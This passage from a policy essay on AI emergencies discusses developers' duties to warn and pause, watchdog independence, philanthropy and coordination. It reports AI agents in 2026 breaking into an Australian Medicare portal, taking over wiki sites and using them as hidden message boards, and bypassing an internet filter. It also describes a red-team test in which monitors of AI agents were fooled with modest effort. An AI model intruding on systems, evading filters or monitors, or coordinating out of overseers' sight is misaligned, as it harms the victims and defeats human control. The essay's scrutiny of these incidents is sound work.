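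| To stop | The firm whose system is doing the harm, and those that supply it | Cause and control | Avoid cutting off services that people can't do without |
| To assist | The few firms able to help in time | Capacity, reinforced by cause, profit or a promise | Bounded time and cost |
| To preserve and share evidence | Any firm that holds the logs, models or accounts involved | Cause, and sole possession | Privacy, security and trade secrets |

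Even a bystander owes a warning, because giving one may take no more than a telephone call. Stopping a system requires control over it, so this duty may fall on a cloud provider that did not cause the harm, once someone shows it what its customer's machines are doing. Assisting strangers requires the most of a firm, and if the firm did nothing wrong, the duty to do so rests almost entirely on Dunfee's argument.

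The duty to preserve and share evidence can be expensive to meet. OpenAI told Australian legislators in October 2026 that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of records, using about 7,000 dedicated processors. Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Only the developers could have run these searches, because nobody else had the records. A small company couldn't afford to search on that scale, but it could keep its logs and let a qualified outsider examine them.

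### The duty to warn: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before the break-in, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

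Emails and messages that the government later tabled in parliament show what happened next. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time, which is probably why other reports put the breach on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past tests and training |
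| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff found the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |

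OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after learning of the access before telling the government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a parliamentary inquiry much the same reason on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said ministers had heard nothing directly because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

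A firm may need to check the facts before it can explain an incident in full, but that is a poor reason to delay a first notice. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Anybody else who found the same flaw could have used it while OpenAI investigated. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw, so an earlier notice would probably have ended the exposure sooner. Kwon conceded the point, telling the inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

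The warning also went to the wrong place. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the government took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. The government's own procedures explain much of the delay, but OpenAI had better contacts available. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

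Little harm seems to have followed. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The incident was nowhere near a crisis, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would behave if lives were at stake, but it does show why the duty to warn matters even when the victim is a national government. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion in 83 days, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to examine why government systems had missed it.

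Early warnings have drawbacks. A developer that reports every suspicious log entry will bury its most serious warnings under trivial ones, and a public notice can point criminals to a flaw before anyone has fixed it. A private message to the affected organisation, marked as preliminary, avoids most of these problems. OpenAI now says it will notify first and investigate with the victim. In the week before the hearing, it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring.

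The government was in no hurry to tell the public either. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Minister Katy Gallagher's staff had just read that OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Had OpenAI applied the longer limit from 12 August, the public would have known by 28 August, 13 days before the government heard.

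OpenAI could choose when to report the breach because no rule set a deadline. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies still decide whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and for standards that would require rapid notification, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The official review was more cautious, recommending that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them.

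In another case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a communally edited German website earlier in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it, and that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't quite answer the claim about executives. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and that such incidents needed more transparency. If the employees are right, this was a worse failure than the Medicare delay, because in the Medicare case the company eventually wrote to the victim without being forced to.

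### Promises to pause

A developer can also promise in advance to stop. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

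Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the careful one loses customers and influence, and the public may be no safer. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a developer that slows down bears the losses alone, while the benefits go to society at large. But this problem already existed in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it committed Anthropic to accept those losses. If the promise lasts only until competitors catch up, the public can't rely on it much in a race.

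Anthropic announced the change openly, and it had made the pledge in its own policy rather than in a contract that someone could enforce, so calling the change a broken promise would be too strong. California's SB 53 similarly allows a large developer to change its published safety framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, but penalises a developer that fails to follow its framework. The law can therefore enforce a promise to pause only while the promise remains in the company's policy.

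Both companies did pause some work in the following months, after their agents had attacked outsiders.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of this kind of training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests with outside parties, and the riskier environments in which it trains models | Several weeks for the training environments, as reported on 31 August |
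| OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools such as internet access | Announced by 25 September, with no end date |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe the August pauses. OpenAI held back particular kinds of training, and Anthropic stopped the activities that had proved most dangerous. None of these pauses was a general halt to AI development. OpenAI's September pause was much broader but applied only to the most capable models and to work with tools.

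Accounts of the September pause differ on its cause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to incidents over the summer. If the first account is right, OpenAI's safeguards failed again 23 days after it ended its August hold. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the decision to the company even though its earlier confidence had proved mistaken.

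The public evidence for all four pauses consists mainly of the companies' own statements. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. A cloud provider could see a large drop in a customer's computer usage, but usage might not fall if the customer moved the machines to other work. OpenAI, for example, was using thousands of processors to search its old records. Customers can at least tell whether a company has released a product. After Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed news that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, anyone could check in October whether the model was on sale, but not whether OpenAI was still training it.

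Independent evaluators working inside the laboratories might fill that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. To verify a pause, the evaluators would need continuous access to records of what each computing cluster is running, and the right to tell the public, without first asking the company, that training had resumed.

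## Civil society and philanthropy: what they add and whom they answer to

The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised to admit will probably come from non-profits, because few other organisations understand frontier models without selling them. Non-profits are part of civil society, the organisations outside government and business. The staff of a charity or union can find out what happened, warn people, help those who were harmed and press the people in charge to act. They can't order a developer to switch off an agent, and their organisation rarely owns the computers involved. Unelected donors pay for much of this work.

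### Five things civil society can do

Outside investigators are most useful when they can get evidence a company wouldn't have published and draw conclusions it wouldn't have chosen. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model, to test the software that monitors the company's agents. METR told its donors that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so a model that has to reason in writing would find it much harder to evade them. Anthropic could have run the same test itself, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe the result.

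Employees often know about a danger before any outsider can investigate it. Their warnings help only if they reach somebody who can act, and many employees would risk too much by giving one. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous according to The Hill, wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. It doesn't protect an engineer who takes the same evidence to a journalist or to METR.

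Local organisations can reach people who ignore or never hear official messages. In April 2020 Ala Stanford, a surgeon in Philadelphia, began testing people for COVID-19 from a van, often in church car parks, because Black residents were falling ill more often than others but getting fewer tests. Residents knew the churches and didn't need a doctor's referral. Her group, the Black Doctors COVID-19 Consortium, later vaccinated people as well, including about 4,000 in one 24-hour session in February 2021.

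In January 2021 Philadelphia also let Philly Fighting COVID, a volunteer group run by a 22-year-old graduate student, open the city's first mass vaccination clinic. Reporters at the radio station WHYY found that the group had abandoned its testing work, set up a for-profit company and adopted a privacy policy that would have let it sell patients' data. The city ended the arrangement within weeks. Both groups were quick and outside government, but Stanford's depended on the goodwill of congregations that could have turned her away. In an AI emergency, with fake warnings circulating alongside real ones, officials would do better to work with groups that have local ties like hers than with whichever volunteers offer the most capacity.

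Charities can pay relief quickly if they already have money, a list of the people affected and a way to pay them. In spring 2020 the charity GiveDirectly worked with Propel, whose app Americans use to check their food-stamp balances, to send $1,000 each to more than 100,000 households. The total was over $100 million, compared with roughly $270 billion in the first round of federal payments, so charity on this scale can only tide some people over until the government pays. Compiling the list would be the hard part after an AI outage, since no app records who lost a week's wages because a freight company's routing system failed. Donors can also help after a government withdraws aid. GiveWell, which recommends charities, reports that after the aid cuts of 2025 the foundation Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

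Campaigners can also put pressure on firms and governments, though large numbers don't guarantee results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories to a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, but no government has imposed one. Employees have more leverage because their companies need them. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter against giving way on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The joint letter showed employees at each company that their rivals' staff objected too. OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, though it said the agreement kept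 limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of that day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

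Several of them run the companies or lead their research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Nolan adds Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research behind their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down. In the text, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they argue that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network,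 who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to have a pause later but didn't want one now.

OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement. The company said it expected the world to need to pace AI at some point and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, which comes close to an endorsement by the company. The signatures of Google and Meta employees, however senior, don't commit their employers.

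This makes the letter an unusual employee warning. The signatories of 2024 were criticising their employers, and nearly half of them hid their names. In 2026 fewer than a quarter hid theirs, and some of their bosses signed too. If governments slowed every company down, each would also lose less than if it stopped alone, so employees who own shares risked little by asking for a slowdown. But the letter is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was itself a warning.

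Some legislators wanted the companies to act first. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the developers to work together to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and tricking people.

### What METR and Redwood could see and publish

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the July attack, and agreed terms with them on 29 July. The terms limited Wijk and colleagues to seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested on whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

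The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. Their main protection was a statement at the top of the report, where they could tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important without an agreed description in the text. They reported no such removal. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others.

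METR has described what a thorough investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The team at OpenAI had much less than that.

| What METR thinks investigators need | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model behind about 95% of the activity |
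| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

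OpenAI told the team that its own researchers couldn't use the research model either. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it read, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

METR had better terms in some respects for its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four could veto the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, until it had approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. The right to withdraw secretly is more worrying than the right to remove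 details, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when the findings looked bad.

METR says it accepts such terms because it needs good relationships with the companies, and in the spring it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

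Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought this fell well short of independence. One argued that OpenAI could refuse access next time, and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an American plane crash, guaranteed by law if necessary. Another thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both are right. The findings deserve considerable weight, but the absence of a subject from the report doesn't mean there was nothing to find.

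Neither METR nor Redwood charged OpenAI a fee. METR relies on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large institutional grant, from a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, described an earlier policy of accepting such gifts, except from senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of its funding. Redwood has received several large grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

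### Private money in a public emergency

Private donors can act quickly because they need few people's permission. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, opened in May 2023 with eight people. Between August and December it received $335,000 in grants chosen by three people, according to *Regranting in 2026*. A government agency would usually have needed a budget and a formal competition first. But two of the three people who chose the grants, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic, whose models Apollo later tested.

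Funding for AI safety is growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

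Some of this money may be counted twice, because funders also give through each other. Even so, Coefficient Giving's 2025 total was 40 times the $10 million a year the US government's AI testing centre receives.

The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that such gifts deserve scrutiny as well as gratitude, because a rich person who pays for a public purpose is exercising power. A shop loses customers if it serves them badly, and a politician can lose an election, but a foundation faces neither risk. In the United States it must spend about 5% of its assets a year and file a tax return, but it can otherwise follow its founder's wishes indefinitely. Taxpayers also contribute. If a donor gives $100 million and the deduction saves her 35% in tax, the public has in effect paid $35 million towards a project it didn't choose.

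Reich still thinks foundations can justify their privileges through "discovery", by paying for long-term experiments that companies find unprofitable and politicians find too risky. Voters and officials can then decide whether to adopt the ones that work. The early funding of AI evaluators fits this argument well, since donors paid METR to develop its methods and European officials now buy its help. Emergency relief fits less well, because a foundation deciding which hospitals get immediate help isn't running an experiment for voters to judge later.

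Emma Saunders-Hastings, also a political theorist, is more concerned with the relationship between donors and everyone else. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) she argues that philanthropy can undermine equality among citizens even when it does good. Large donors may take over decisions that people should make together. They may also be paternalistic and attach conditions because they think they know better than the recipients. Suppose an AI company's foundation offered to pay for repairs at the water companies if they installed the company's own monitoring agent. Residents might get clean water sooner, but a donor would have made a lasting choice about their water supply when nobody could easily refuse.

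Beth Breeze, a scholar of philanthropy, warns in *In Defence of Philanthropy* (2021) that constant criticism of philanthropy may discourage giving without replacing it with anything better. Voters gain no control over the money a billionaire keeps unless the government taxes it. Elected officials can also neglect a danger, and a donor who disagrees with them may be the only one willing to fund research on it. Governments also supervise foundations to some extent. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025.

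These replies justify private giving better than they justify donors' control over how recipients use the money. In the water example, the foundation could pay just as quickly into a fund that the local authorities manage, with no conditions about software, and the residents' representatives would still decide how to use the money. A donor who worries that incompetent officials would waste it could fairly ask for published accounts or give to a local clinic instead, but that worry doesn't justify requiring the donor's own product.

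Foundations whose wealth comes from AI companies have a further problem, because they may profit or lose from the work they fund. OpenAI's restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation with the power to appoint the company's directors and a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. The $250 million that the bulletin expected in 2026 would be about 0.2% of the stake's 2025 value, and the bulletin counted only two staff working on AI safety. An investigation that found OpenAI's models unsafe could reduce the value of the foundation's assets. The staff might fund one anyway, but an applicant could reasonably decide to propose work less likely to hurt OpenAI.

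Anthropic's wealth will raise the same question. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and at the company's November value of almost $2 trillion, each 1% of the shares is worth nearly $20 billion. By Reich's argument, this money would be best spent on research that governments can later take over. Saunders-Hastings's argument suggests that the founders should also give up control over who receives it. Both would be easier if the founders sold their shares first, since a fund that no longer held Anthropic shares would lose nothing when a grantee criticised the company.

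### How independent are the watchdogs?

Civil-society organisations are legally independent of AI companies, but those that know most about frontier models depend on the companies in several ways.

| Tie to the companies | Example | Safeguard in use or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' wealth | Foundations and individuals who hold shares in AI companies | METR's ban on donations from frontier developers' employees |
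| Free computing | About $400,000 in credits for the July investigation | Publishing the amount |
| Access | Companies decide whom to invite and on what terms | A legal right of access after serious incidents |
| Secrecy | Evaluators can't freely discuss unreleased models | A public statement on what the company removed |
| Staff | Watchdogs and developers recruit the same researchers | Selling shares; an end to agreements that forbid criticism |

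The rules on donations have gaps. METR's ban covers current employees but doesn't clearly cover former employees or early investors. Open Philanthropy barred its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but the rule didn't bind its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Many watchdogs also depend on the same few funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's main supporters, and the last two also appear on METR's list. If those funders lost interest in a question, several organisations might stop working on it at the same time.

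Researchers who leave AI companies bring ties with them. Barnes worked at OpenAI and signed a release that barred her from disparaging it, though legal advice later suggested that the agreement was probably unenforceable. She sold her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest. A rule against hiring former company employees would exclude most of the expertise. METR also has to offer salaries competitive with the companies', which makes it more dependent on large donors.

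Secrecy could matter most in a crisis. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved learn about certain unreleased models, which they discuss under code names. An evaluator might therefore discover a serious danger and have no permission to tell the people it threatens. The companies have a fair reason for caution. METR (2026) disclosed that in March a researcher's poorly secured dashboard had let attackers steal an access key for publicly available models. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, although the breach had in principle exposed some sensitive model output.

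The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how investigators can use a company's expertise without needing its goodwill. Congress funds the board, which can compel companies to hand over evidence. After a crash, the board needs the manufacturer's engineers to help collect the facts, but they don't write its analysis. The manufacturer also can't end the investigation. Congress has given no one similar powers to investigate AI incidents.

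Until it does, the companies could write some of this protection into their agreements with the evaluators they have promised to admit. Each agreement could guarantee access for a fixed period and require public notice if either side ended it early. It could also let evaluators warn the government about imminent danger without asking the company first.

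## Dividing the tasks and coordinating the response

A large AI emergency would involve dozens of organisations, including cloud providers, banks, hospitals, charities and ministries in several countries. An agreement between a developer and its evaluators settles what only two of them will do. The response could fail even if each organisation did its own job well. For example, one cloud provider might close an attacker's accounts, and the attacker might then move to another provider.

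### Three roles for business and civil society

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes how companies and civil society could share the work of managing AI risks. The three roles it describes concern the risks of advanced AI in general, so the last column of the table applies each one to an emergency.

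| Role | Who | Preparation | Possible use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing technical and operational risks | Developers, cloud providers, firms that deploy AI | Dedicated AI risk staff, formal routes for passing a problem upwards, documented safety cases | Outsiders can reach somebody with the power to stop a system |
| Shaping incentives | Large purchasers, investors, insurers, industry groups | Safety terms in contracts, due diligence and assurance | A contract already settles who may suspend a service |
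| Supporting social stability and public trust | Employers, philanthropies, unions, professional bodies, community organisations | Retraining plans, stronger local resilience, credible information about AI | Advances on wages, local relief, warnings that people can check |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Cibralic and colleagues expect safety cases from frontier developers, cloud providers and firms that use AI for high-risk work, but ask much less of smaller firms. A freight company that plans its routes with a model, for example, would name a responsible executive, list everywhere it uses AI, rank those uses by risk and write down how a dispatcher can override the model. In the six-day outage described earlier, a company with such a list would have known on the first morning which deliveries were at risk, though it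 would still have needed enough dispatchers to plan them by hand.

The proposals come from a review of existing research, interviews with people in business and civil society, and five simulated crises that RAND designed. This is a reasonable way to find out what companies and charities think they could do under existing laws and market conditions. It can't show whether the measures reduce harm, because that would require comparing organisations that adopted them with others that didn't. People in business may also prefer measures that cost their own firms little. Given these limits, the report's subtitle is right to call the findings "early".

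The three roles also work at different speeds. An insurer can refuse to renew a careless firm's policy next year, but it can do little in the first hour of an attack. Tasks are assigned only to kinds of organisation, which does not determine which of three capable security firms should act first.

### Why coordination ranks so high

Mengesha and colleagues approach the problem from the government's side. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top. The team thinks this works badly for AI because experts disagree widely about what is likely. It proposes instead to look for abilities that would be useful in many emergencies, which defence planners call capability-based planning.

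Planners start by writing a varied set of scenarios. The team's pilot covered loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Within each of these four classes, three either-or distinctions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, produce eight combinations, and planners write a scenario for each. This is meant to stop them from choosing only the dangers they already have in mind. Of the 15 scenarios the US once used for national emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

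The planners then list the capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "a deployed model". For every capability in every scenario, raters decide whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3.

The same ratings can serve governments with different priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it applies, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2. A "decisive-only" rule raises the effectiveness threshold to E = 3. Suppose there are ten scenarios. A joint command centre helps somewhat in nine of them (E = 2) but is never decisive. A tool for shutting down a deployed model is decisive in three (E = 3) and useless in the rest. If neither does much damage, the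 command centre scores 90% under the no-regret rule and 0% under the decisive-only rule, while the shutdown tool scores 30% under both.

The pilot produced much the same pattern. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries led the ranking under nearly every rule. When the team counted only decisive capabilities, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 4%, and the score for containing a deployed model reached 32%.

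Coordination is therefore a sensible first investment, and a government can make it before deciding which AI danger worries it most. But a government that invested in nothing else could reach everyone involved and still have no means of stopping the model. The ratings also leave out what each capability would cost to build. The exact percentages are as tentative as the team's other results, but the general finding is easier to believe, because almost any emergency requires somebody to find the right people and get them to agree.

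Past crises offer some support for preparing this early. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, examined the financial crisis of 2007–08, the COVID-19 pandemic and the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. It concludes that governing through a crisis works best when it draws on institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. The Financial Stability Board, which countries created in 2009 to watch over the financial system, replaced a forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is central to the country's response to cyberattacks, had opened only months before WannaCry.

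COVID-19 shows the risk of relying on this too much. The World Health Organization was more than 70 years old, yet Wilkinson and colleagues describe the global response as disjointed. They also focus mainly on the rules that countries agree on after a crisis, so their cases are better evidence about reform than about the first day of a response.

Chatham House recommends preparing several things in advance:

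- emergency channels between companies and governments, and among companies along the supply chain;
- a formal role in crises for national AI safety institutes, which now mostly do research and testing;
- teams of technical experts from allied countries who can work across borders;
- draft agreements that governments can adopt quickly once they have the political will.

Drafting agreements in advance has worked before. American officials had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of potent greenhouse gases, years before countries agreed to one in Kigali in 2016. The study describes the United States and China as deadlocked over AI, which may make them unlikely to draft anything together, but it argues that governments can discuss a text without promising to sign it. That seems plausible for a list of emergency contacts, but less so for inspections of each other's models.

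### What already exists

The United States gained several new arrangements for AI emergencies in the second half of 2026, all voluntary for companies. The October guidance on control incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA contains ten practices (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The guidance addresses only organisations that train or test agents, so a bank attacked by such an agent would need a different plan.

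NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists six signatories to the White House accord of 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures might prevent some emergencies, but they don't settle who does what once one begins. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services, did not sign.

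In October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a White House AI task force, which officials call the Super Intelligence Force or "SI Force". Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he can call on technical experts that the government's small AI testing centre lacks. His post gives him no general power over private firms, but he can remind the six signatories of their promises, as he did in December.

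Warnings could also go through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, or through the long-standing cooperation between the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). In June 2026, CyberScoop reported, those agencies jointly predicted that advanced AI hacking abilities would be widely available within the year.

### Appeals for a larger effort

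Companies have asked for more help than these arrangements provide. On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations published an open letter calling for a "global surge" in cyber defence. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, along with security firms and payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). They believe defenders have a short time to use AI to find and fix old flaws before attackers make full use of it.

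The letter's signatories asked all organisations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses, and security companies to make AI-powered defence available to operators of critical infrastructure. They asked governments to coordinate across borders and pay to protect essential services that lack money or staff. They asked AI developers to offer access to models, funding and training, and to keep autonomous agents traceable. But a task given to a whole industry is hard to enforce. A small hospital, for example, could not tell from the letter which company should send it an engineer.

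Public Citizen, an American consumer group, replied the same day. Its director of federal AI policy, JB Branch, accused the industry of fighting regulation for years and then asking for public help with a danger it had helped create. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports his demand for binding rules and independent oversight of the companies if the threat is serious enough for urgent government action. He added that the industry's plan would make Silicon Valley richer without protecting the public from the way companies develop AI.

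Branch has a point about money, since several signatories sell the defensive tools governments would buy. Yet the water companies need protection whoever created the danger, and they can't wait for Congress to pass a law. A government could address both concerns by attaching conditions to the money. For example, a developer that wanted public cyber-defence contracts would have to report serious incidents by a fixed deadline and let independent investigators examine them.

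Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a similar case for public leadership. On 18 November they wrote to Clayton that defences were not keeping pace with AI's growing ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Their examples included flaws AI had found in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. They argued that the country could not rely on individual companies to solve a problem that affects the whole digital economy. They wanted faster deployment of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. In October they had asked Clayton for a national strategy on AI safety and cyber defence.

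Their letter is more useful than the companies' appeal in one respect, because it gives the job to a particular person, Clayton. But much of the job would require money and legal powers that only Congress can provide.

### The encryption warnings

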